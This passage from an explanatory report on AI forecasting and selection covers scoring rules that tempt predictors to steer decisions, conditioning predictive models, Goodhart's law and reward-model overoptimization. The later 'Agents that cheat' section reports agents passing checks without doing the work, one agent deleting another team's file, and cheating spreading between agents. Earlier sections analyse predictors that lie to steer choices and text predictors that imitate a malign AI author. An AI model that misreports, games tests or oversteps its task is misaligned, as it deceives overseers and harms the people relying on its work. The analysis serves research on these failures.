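The entries for Scientist AI describe what the design is meant to do.

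| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle | Scientist AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What will the company earn if nobody publishes a forecast? | Yes | No, because people always read the answer | Yes |
| What will it earn once people have read the forecast? | No | Yes, from a list of figures, but the answer may be chosen for its effect | Yes, if the scaffold finds a fixed point |
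| Which of these 32 components is faulty? | Yes, but it learns only from erasures | Yes | Yes |
| Did heart disease cause a death that nobody investigated? | No, because there is no outcome to score | Only as people would later judge it | Yes, if the Predictor has learned the difference between truth and opinion |
| What will an expert's report say? | Yes, including anything manipulative in it | No, the answer is too long | Yes, as a prediction of what the expert will say |

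People can combine the first two designs. A central bank could ask a counterfactual oracle to pick next June's inflation rate from a list of 20 figures, spaced half a point apart. The oracle would get no reward for influencing inflation, and its answer would have no room for a persuasive message. The bank would still have to hide some of the forecasts, and the answer would still describe an economy in which nobody had seen it.

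An organisation that already uses a language model for forecasting could adopt one rule from Scientist AI without building the rest. It could exclude the results of its published forecasts when it trains the model and when it decides which version to keep. It could safely make an exception for forecasts that can't affect what they predict, such as those about the weather in Dallas. But for share prices and bank runs, it would have to ignore much of its most recent evidence about how well the model performs.

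## Asking what would happen if

When a government decides whether to guarantee deposits based on the announced risk of a bank run, every announcement can turn out wrong. The government can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one with the guarantee and one without it. If these are 10% and 70%, both can be right. When the government then gives the guarantee, the 10% forecast applies.

A conditional prediction is a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a stated action or a stated condition holds. Hudson points out that a forecast affects the outcome through people's response to it, so specifying that response in the question removes this influence. The answers also form a convenient table for making decisions, with a row for each action and a probability for each outcome.

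The condition has to describe the response in enough detail that the forecast can't influence it. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. The forecast can still influence what she orders. For instance, a prediction that the meal will be disappointing can lead her to choose a cheap dish. Similarly, if the hospital managers ask only about "plan A", the forecast can still affect how carefully the nurses carry it out.

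### Receiving a treatment and being assigned to it

Suppose the hospital network has a treatment for a dangerous complication. The treatment raises one-year survival from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors mostly give it to the patients who need it most, so 80% of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20% of untreated ones.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
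| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated | 400 of 800 survive | 190 of 200 survive | 590 of 1,000 survive |
| Untreated | 80 of 200 survive | 720 of 800 survive | 800 of 1,000 survive |

The managers ask a predictor how likely a patient is to survive if she receives the treatment and if she doesn't. The correct answers are 59% and 80%. If the managers stop using the treatment because of these answers, 90 more of these 2,000 patients die. Training the predictor on more records with a proper scoring rule would only bring its answers closer to 59% and 80%.

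The managers wanted to know what would happen if they decided who got the treatment. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) writes the two questions differently. P(y | X = x) is the probability of y among cases where X happens to be x, and P(y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x by deliberate outside action. Such an action overrides one mechanism, here the doctors' habit of treating the sickest, and leaves the others alone. If the network treated all 2,000 patients, half of them would be severe cases, and survival would be

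0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%.

If it treated nobody, survival would be 65%. The treatment raises survival by 7.5 percentage points, although the conditional forecasts made it look 21 points worse than doing nothing.

Asking about one kind of patient at a time also helps. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) studies such questions, which ask about the effect of an action given some other known fact. For a severe case, the chance of survival is 50% with treatment and 40% without, which is the comparison a doctor needs. But this works only if nothing besides severity affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's survival. If doctors also avoid treating frail patients and nobody records frailty, the comparison is still biased.

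Adding a fact to the condition can also make the answer more misleading. Suppose a follow-up clinic sees only patients who had the treatment or who have diabetes. All of its untreated patients then have diabetes, so its treated patients would do better than its untreated ones even if the treatment did nothing.

The safest remedy is to assign treatment at random. The network could assign 1,000 patients by lottery, half to each group, and ask, "If the lottery assigns this patient to treatment, how likely is she to survive the year?" Severe cases would be about equally common in both groups, so the ordinary conditional answer would also be the answer about intervening. With 500 patients in each group, the 7.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The drawback is that treating the other 500 patients as well would have saved about 38 of them.

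Many conditions are too large to decide by lottery. In Alexander's question about a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election, a recession could cause both events, so a high conditional probability wouldn't show that electing Democrats causes crashes. Likewise, when the managers ask what will happen if they close a ward, a good predictor may infer that the network is short of money and forecast more deaths because of the shortage. They can reduce the problem by explaining the closure in the question, for example by saying that the roof needs repair and the budget is unchanged.

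### A forecast can steer the choice

Suppose now that a patient's chance of recovery really is 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B, that the predictor knows this, and that the doctor always chooses the plan with the better forecast. The log score applies only to the plan she chooses, because nobody sees what the other would have done. If the predictor is honest, she chooses A, and its expected score is

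0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If it says that A has only a 20% chance, she chooses B, and the expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The lie scores better because failure under B is easier to predict than a coin toss under A. Checking the predictor's record wouldn't expose the lie, because the forecast for B was accurate and nobody tests the forecast for A.

Hudson takes this example from Othman and Sandholm, who also proved a general result in 2010. If there is one predictor, and the decision maker always takes the action with the forecast she likes best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that she takes the best action and that the predictor is honest about it. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't give a higher score for a recovery than for a death. Symmetric rules are useful because nobody has to put a value on every possible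 outcome before training begins.

Forecasters who compete to improve on each other's estimates can have a different reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If she reports both chances truthfully, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports solar truthfully but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an expected 2/9 of a point.

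These calculations show what would score best. Whether a real system behaves this way depends on its training, for instance on whether developers keep the models that score best when in use.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues' first remedy is to choose at random, with some chance for every action, and to divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the doctor chooses the plan with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. An honest predictor's expected score is

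0.9 × (−0.69/0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.56/0.1) = −1.25.

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them. If it reports a 20% chance for A, its expected score for A falls to −0.92 and the total to −1.48. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the less likely ones count for proportionately more, the expected grade is the same as if the assistant marked them all.

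*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same kind of rule to learning agents that report to a decision maker. The remedy also fits the hospital's lottery, because a known random choice makes the patients comparable and removes the reward for steering.

The drawback is that the doctor must sometimes choose the plan she thinks is worse. If she does so for 10% of patients, 2.5 fewer patients per 100 recover. At 1%, the loss is only 0.25 recoveries per 100, but only one patient in 100 provides evidence about plan B, and the score for the prediction about that patient is multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues prove that a market which rewards honesty about every action must give every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people can't credibly promise to take a sufficiently terrible action at random. For example, few hospital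 managers would agree to a one-in-a-thousand chance of closing every emergency department.

### Paying for the result

Another approach is to ask for a recommendation and give the predictor a share of whatever follows. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show how to do this while also learning how good the recommended action is expected to be. Let y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if she doesn't. The predictor recommends a plan, reports a chance m of recovery, and receives

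m × y − m²/2.

The predictor in effect buys m shares that each pay 1 if the patient recovers, at a price that starts at zero and rises with each purchase. It should buy until the price equals the expected value of a share. Recommending plan A and honestly reporting 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.125. Reporting 0.8 for plan A lowers this to 0.08, and recommending plan B earns at most 0.03.

This reveals only the average value of the recommended action. Suppose one plan leaves every patient moderately disabled, another cures half of them and kills the rest, and the network values the two results equally on average. The payment then gives the predictor no strict incentive to say which result it expects. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any rule with good incentives for the recommendation has this limit. A bonus for getting other details right would favour actions with predictable results.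 Under a Brier score with a maximum of 1, for example, the predictor would earn 1 for recommending an action that is certain to turn out badly, but only 0.25 for recommending a good action with four equally likely outcomes.

The network also has to measure the result it rewards. If it uses its own death records, the predictor gets a higher reward by recommending that very ill patients go home. This is worse than the earlier problem with those records, because the predictor is now rewarded for lowering the recorded number as well as for forecasting it. The managers could instead rate each result afterwards, but then the predictor's reward would depend on their approval. Hudson adds that an outcome may change what people value or whether they can report it honestly.

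### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's own remedy is to use at least two predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With n predictors, a proper scoring rule s and an outcome o, predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − [sum of s(pⱼ, o) over the other predictors] / (n − 1),

where each p is a predictor's forecast for the action taken. The scores always add up to zero. If the decision maker switches to an action with a more predictable outcome, everyone's score improves, and the subtraction cancels the gain.

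She also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In the simplest version, she believes whichever forecast for an action she likes better, so that one predictor can't stop her from choosing a good action by giving an overly pessimistic forecast. The table applies this rule to plans A and B, using the log score.

| Reports | Plan chosen | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
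| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| First says A has a 20% chance, second is honest | A | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| First says B has a 90% chance, second is honest | B | −1.19 | 1.19 |
| Both say A has a 20% chance | B | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the doctor chooses the wrong plan, but either predictor could gain 0.22 by switching to the truth, so the lie is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and that the forecasts for that action are honest.

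The forecasts for the actions she rejects may still be somewhat wrong, since they are never scored. If she also wants those forecasts to be accurate, she can choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, she never has to risk a catastrophic action.

The method also works with a long list of actions. The decision maker can split the list in half, ask the predictors about both halves, and continue with the better one, which reduces 1,024 care plans to one in ten rounds. Hudson shows that the predictors still have no incentive to give false predictions in the early rounds.

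Another theorem shows that zero-sum scoring is the only kind of symmetric scoring that can give this guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get the guarantee by accident.

### Hudson's experiment

Hudson tested the method in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined how likely each outcome was after each action. A simulated decision maker read the forecasts and favoured actions with high expected value. Hudson set up the training to reward steering, so it calculated how each forecast would change the decision and adjusted the model accordingly.

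Models trained on their own scores alone became the most accurate about the chosen action, because they had influenced the choice. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer the decision. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. Hudson speculates that this was because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. When the two predictions were identical, zero-sum scoring worked about as well as ignoring the effect. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule and the number of predictors, but all the experiments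 took place in a very small invented world.

### When one predictor knows more

Hudson's theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. To see why this matters, suppose the first predictor knows that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has 10%. The second believes that A has 40% and B has 50%, and reports those probabilities.

If the first predictor is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the predictor beats its rival by an average of 0.08. If it instead says that A has a 40% chance, the doctor chooses B, because the second predictor gives B a 50% chance. The first predictor's honest forecast of 10% for B then beats its rival's by 0.37. It gains by steering her towards the plan its rival is most wrong about, and the patient's chance of recovery drops from 60% to 10%.

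Using two copies of one model with the same information makes this less likely, and Hudson's experiment with slightly different predictions didn't produce such lies. But the two copies probably also make the same mistakes, and neither gains anything from an error they share. Another option is to have one predictor recommend a plan and receive a share of the result, while the other receives an ordinary score for its forecast about that plan. The two don't need to know the same things, but somebody again has to measure the result.

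| Method | What it requires | Which reports it makes honest | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice among all actions | A known chance for every action | Forecasts for every action | Someone must occasionally take a bad action |
| A share of the result | A measure of how good the result is | The recommendation and its expected value | The predictor gains by exploiting flaws in the measure |
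| Zero-sum scores | Two or more predictors with the same information | The forecast for the best action | A better-informed predictor may still gain by steering |

### Predictors with a stake in the decision

All three methods assume that the predictor cares only about the reward the method gives it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers experts who also care about the decision. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster how likely rain is, to help her choose between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it.

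Boutilier proposes paying compensation that cancels this interest. If the kickback is $50, the mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score and add $50 whenever she chooses the park. The forecaster then gets the extra $50 either way, and only accuracy affects the rest of his pay. The mayor has to know how large the kickback is. For cases where she knows it only roughly, Boutilier gives limits on how far the forecaster will exaggerate and how much the mayor can lose.

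If an AI system has learned an unintended goal, its developers may not know that it has a stake in the decision, let alone how large that stake is. Zero-sum scoring wouldn't necessarily help. If two copies of a model both had the goal of getting the doctor to choose plan B, each could report that plan A has a 20% chance. Either copy could raise its score by 0.22 by reporting its true estimate, but neither would if it valued plan B more than that.

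### What a condition implies

The condition in a question can also be an outcome rather than an action. Suppose the managers want a plan for better care and ask, "If our recorded deaths fall by half next year, what will we have done?" Suppose also that the predictor gives a 1 in 500 chance that better care halves the number and a 1 in 50 chance that a new way of counting does. If the number halves, the new way of counting is ten times as likely to be the reason, so the predictor's best answer describes a change in how deaths are recorded.

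*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in language models that have learned only to predict text. Such a model treats a prompt as the start of a document and predicts how it continues, so the prompt sets a condition for the prediction. That condition can only be that someone observed the text. For example, a prompt can't specify that a war has ended, only that a news report says so.

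They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. This is a reasonable prediction of what would follow such a title. When they presented the document as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. The condition had changed what kind of author the model was predicting, though nobody could tell whether this was its best attempt at a solution. (Further training had already shaped this version of GPT-3.5, so it wasn't a pure text predictor.)

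### An excellent paper from the future

Someone might ask a much more capable text predictor for an excellent paper on AI safety, dated a year from now. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it would predict a paper written by an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly had human players, but by 2022 an AI was the obvious explanation. As AI systems improve, a predictor becomes more likely to make the same inference about excellent research.

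An AI author would be dangerous if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers didn't intend. It might write a paper that looked like a solution but served to manipulate its readers. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that humans publish such a paper within the year. Suppose it also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned superintelligence exists by then, and a 1 in 2 chance that this system would publish one. The AI explanation has a probability of 1 in 2,000, so given that the paper exists, the chance that the AI wrote it is

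0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0001) = 83%.

For a modest paper that humans have a 1 in 10 chance of writing, the same calculation gives about 0.5%.

The predictor would be answering correctly, with no bad intentions of its own. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent or have seen a superintelligence's writing. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher whose advice nobody should follow because they are doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Such imitations would probably be much less persuasive than a real superintelligence's writing, but hundreds of them could still do harm.

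### Conditions that point to a human author

Hubinger and colleagues consider many ways to make the predictor more likely to predict a human author, and they are frank about the weaknesses.

| Proposal | Weakness they admit |
| --- | --- |
| Ask for work from the very near future | Humans are even less likely to have done it so soon |
| Specify an event that slows AI, such as a war that destroys chip factories | A superintelligence may already exist and be faking the evidence |
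| Train only on old data and ask about the past | The model loses useful data and may know less |
| Specify that AI developers used a safe method | People must already know which methods are safe |
| Ask the model which condition to use | People must be able to trust that answer too |
| Divide the work among many short predictions | Each one is another chance to predict a malign AI |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may remain, and an AI could get humans to write for it |
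| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful answers take this form, and the checker may have flaws |
| Ask for less | The model's most advanced abilities go unused |

The second weakness also limits most of the other proposals. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden superintelligence already exists and would arrange whatever evidence the prompt describes. Suppose it also assigns a 1 in 200 chance to the specified war, and a 1 in 10 chance that human researchers who survived the war would eventually write the paper. The probability that humans wrote the paper after the war is then 1 in 2,000, so the superintelligence is twice as likely to be the author. Each detail that makes a condition safer can also make it less probable, which makes faked evidence a relatively more likely explanation.

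The same reasoning causes trouble for a counterfactual oracle built from a text predictor. People could specify that a random device had signaled them to ignore the predictor's answer. If the device rarely gives that signal, the predictor may assign a higher probability to someone having tampered with the device than to the signal being genuine.

Dividing the work also has a limit. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of coming from a malign AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 predictions does. People can't safely feed each result into the next prompt either, because it is stranger for a year's worth of research to appear overnight than over a year.

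Asking for less is the most practical of these proposals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest ordering requests by difficulty and stopping where the model's answers no longer improve, because a more ambitious request would then only add risk. They don't expect carefully chosen conditions to work for tasks beyond what a group of very capable humans could do in a few years.

### Models with further training

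Most people now use language models that developers have trained beyond text prediction, to follow instructions, win approval and complete tasks. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model trained this way might still be a predictor, but with a fixed condition, as if every document began "The following is a helpful answer". They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, and in 2023 they thought it plausible but uncertain.

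There is some mathematical support for it. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues cite a result that training with this penalty approximates Bayesian updating. In its ideal form, an answer x with original probability p₀(x) and reward r(x) ends up with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If 10% of a model's answers are helpful and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, a β of 0.5 raises the share of helpful answers to 45%. A β of 0.1 raises it to more than 99.9%.

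But the reward doesn't determine which condition the model adopts, because "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same reward throughout training. Most developers have trained their assistants to act as AIs. Hubinger and colleagues advise against doing this at all, since the model may then predict what AIs in general would do.

Further training might also turn the predictor into an agent that pursues high reward. Hubinger and colleagues say none of their proposed conditions would make such an agent safe. The two are very hard to tell apart, because an agent can write the same answers as a predictor.

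Their argument about the excellent paper therefore applies only loosely to today's assistants. Developers have rewarded these models for carrying out requests, so a request for an excellent paper works mainly as an instruction and less as evidence that such a paper exists. If an assistant writes a bad paper, the more likely cause is that its training rewarded the wrong things, such as the convincing but wrong answers that Wen and colleagues found. The argument applies more directly to models without this further training. It may also apply to an assistant if its training left it predicting some AI character that nobody deliberately chose.

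The more ordinary version of the problem affects any good forecaster, whatever its training, because a condition is evidence about its causes. People can check for this by first asking how likely the condition is and what would probably cause it. If the hospital managers had done this, they would have learned about the new way of counting deaths before asking for a plan.

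## Choosing the option with the best prediction

Once the hospital managers have a forecast for every care plan, they will probably adopt the plan with the best forecast. When all 50 plans were equally good, this led them to expect about 225 fewer deaths a year, a reduction that did not happen. Real plans differ in quality, so choosing by forecast usually does some good, but the chosen plan still tends to be worse than its forecast.

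Suppose a predictor forecasts the values of 1,000 plans. The true values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictor is honest and unbiased, but each forecast has an independent error drawn from the same distribution. On average, the highest forecast is then about 4.6, and the plan that gets it is worth about 2.3.

A plan can have the highest forecast because it is good or because its forecast is too high. Here the true values and the errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead over the mean forecast. The disappointment comes from choosing the highest forecast, since the forecast for a plan picked by lottery would have been right on average.

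Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The optimizer's curse* and suggested that it may be one reason why decision makers grow sceptical of analysts. Their simplest example, quoted on the web page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. With errors of the same size as above, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, and this was still the case after Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulations in 2007.

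### Correcting for luck

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". If the average plan is worth m, the true values have standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation e, then a plan with forecast u has an expected value of

m + (u − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

In the example, the fraction is one half, so a forecast of 4.6 becomes 2.3. The managers can estimate e by comparing old forecasts with results. They can then calculate s, because the variance of the forecasts is s² + e².

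Halving every forecast leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking can change if some forecasts are less reliable than others. For example, if one plan has a forecast of 4 with an error standard deviation of 2, and another has a forecast of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, the adjusted values are 0.8 and 1.6. The managers should therefore choose the plan with the lower forecast.

A well-trained predictor may already make this adjustment. The raw forecasts in the example have an average squared error of 1, and the halved ones have 0.5, so a proper scoring rule applied to a representative sample of plans would train the predictor to halve them. The managers need to know whether it has done so, because otherwise they might halve the forecasts a second time. The adjustment also doesn't lead them to a better plan. The best of the 1,000 plans is worth about 3.2 on average, but the one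 they choose is still worth only 2.3.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Random error is only one reason why selection makes a measurement less reliable. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

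| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measurement also selects for error | The winning care plan owes half its lead to luck |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | Someone changes the measurement without changing what it was meant to track | A teacher raises the students' marks, and they have learned nothing more |
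| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measurement | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

(The cobra story is set in colonial India and may not be true.)

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional form "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, by using Bayes. These claims are compatible because the managers can use the Bayesian formula to form a correct expectation, but no formula will get them the 3.2.

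The formula is much less help with the extremal form. Suppose that c phone calls a week improve a patient's health by c − c²/20 points, because a few calls help but too many exhaust her. In the hospital's records nobody gets more than two calls, so a predictor that has learned the straight line 0.9c is never wrong by more than 0.05 points on past cases. A search for the best number of calls then reaches 20, where the predictor forecasts a gain of 18 points and the true gain is zero. Past errors did not reveal this problem, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal form as especially frightening.

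The same thing happens in software. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of telling a coding agent to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. The agent can write tests that run every line without checking whether the results are correct.

Doctors gave the treatment mostly to severe cases, so untreated patients survived more often. If the managers withdrew the treatment because of that difference in survival, they would run into the causal form. The adversarial form requires another party with a stake in the choice, such as a company that words its proposal to suit the predictor, or a predictor that misreports to influence a doctor's decision.

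### Rare errors that are very large

The harm from selection depends heavily on the largest errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

The table repeats the example with both kinds of error. The heavy-tailed errors also have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the chance of an error larger than x, in either direction, is 0.19/x³ for every x above 0.58.

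| Plans searched | Winner's forecast, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's forecast, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 62 | 0.1 |

When prediction errors are normally distributed, searching more plans finds better ones, though the chosen plan also falls further short of its forecast. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, the plan with the highest forecast out of a million is barely better than one picked at random. Its forecast of 62 almost certainly comes from an error of about 62, and an error that large can put a mediocre plan first as easily as a good one.

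Someone who knew this error distribution wouldn't choose the plan with the highest forecast. Plans with a forecast of 3.5 have a true value of about 1.9 on average, whereas those with a forecast of 10 average only 0.4. The managers may not know the distribution, because an error larger than 10 occurs in only about one in 5,200 plans, and they would probably not find one by checking 200 old forecasts.

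Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for forecasts that equal the true value plus an independent error. They select only the options with a forecast above some threshold. If the error has a heavy enough tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

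Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which plans with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. The forecasts are unbiased and every error is light-tailed. But sufficiently high forecasts nearly always belong to the middling plans, so a search for the highest forecast ends with a plan worth no more than about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, but the point stands.)

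### Worlds chosen for looking good

Selection can also favor options that mislead the person judging them, even if every prediction is perfect. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong imagined asking an AI to describe possible future worlds in detail, so that people could inspect them and choose one. A malicious AI could design what he called a siren world, which seems irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering. The suffering could go unnoticed because people can inspect only a small part of a whole world.

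Armstrong then considered the case without a malicious AI. If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will still find them. It will also find marketing worlds, which are extremely good at impressing an inspector but conceal nothing in particular. A truly happy world would probably impress the inspector less than these, because its inhabitants wouldn't spend their time demonstrating their happiness.

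More careful inspection changes which worlds are chosen, but they are still the ones that do best under inspection. Armstrong's remedy was to search less, for example by accepting the first world that seems good enough. Suppose one world in 1,000 is good and one in a billion is a marketing world. A search of 10,000 worlds finds about ten good ones and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a marketing world. A search of ten billion will almost certainly include one. Searching less works only if marketing worlds are much rarer than good ones, which is plausible, but Armstrong didn't prove it.

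### Training as a search

Training a model on a score also selects for whatever gets the best prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it selects for answers that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training will teach the model to give that kind of answer, even though nobody compares a list of options.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, optimised GPT-3 models against these smaller reward models, and measured how the gold score changed.

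They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probabilities P of each answer with the original probabilities Q:

KL = sum of P × ln(P/Q).

For best-of-n this equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

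d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score of 1.0 at n = 147. By n = 60,000, the largest number they tried, the score would be down to 0.66.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the prediction. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep preferring longer ones even after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

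Kwa and colleagues later looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They suspect that the gold score fell because the errors were not independent of quality. The 2022 models are small by today's standards, and the gold standard was also a model, so the curves are better evidence of the general pattern than of how large the problem is now. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

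### Agents that cheat

Developers often use automatic checks to score AI agents on long tasks. An agent can pass such a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Since December 2026, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reported the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

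| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

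In one run, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The small differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be explained that way. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

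Cheating rates depend on the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that more capable models in that study were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers blame training methods.

Cheating matters to anyone who picks a model by its test results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. For some models, the kind of score that gets published was up to five times too high. Suppose one model solves 30% of tasks honestly and passes another 5% by cheating, while a rival solves 20% honestly and passes another 25% by cheating. A buyer who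 compares pass rates will choose the rival, even though it solves fewer tasks honestly.

Increasingly stern instructions not to cheat reduced the models' cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of these instructions, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

Punishing cheats during training has a similar weakness. Suppose a monitor catches nine cheating methods out of ten. The tenth still earns full marks every time, whereas honest work on a hard task might succeed three times in ten, so training favours the cheat that the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead let the model learn from flagged cheats, but only in a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. Deleting them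 also removed cheats that the monitor had missed. They tested this only on small models with simple monitors.

Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A team that searches for solutions together can't rely on discarding the bad ones at the end, because other agents may have copied them by then.

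### Searching less

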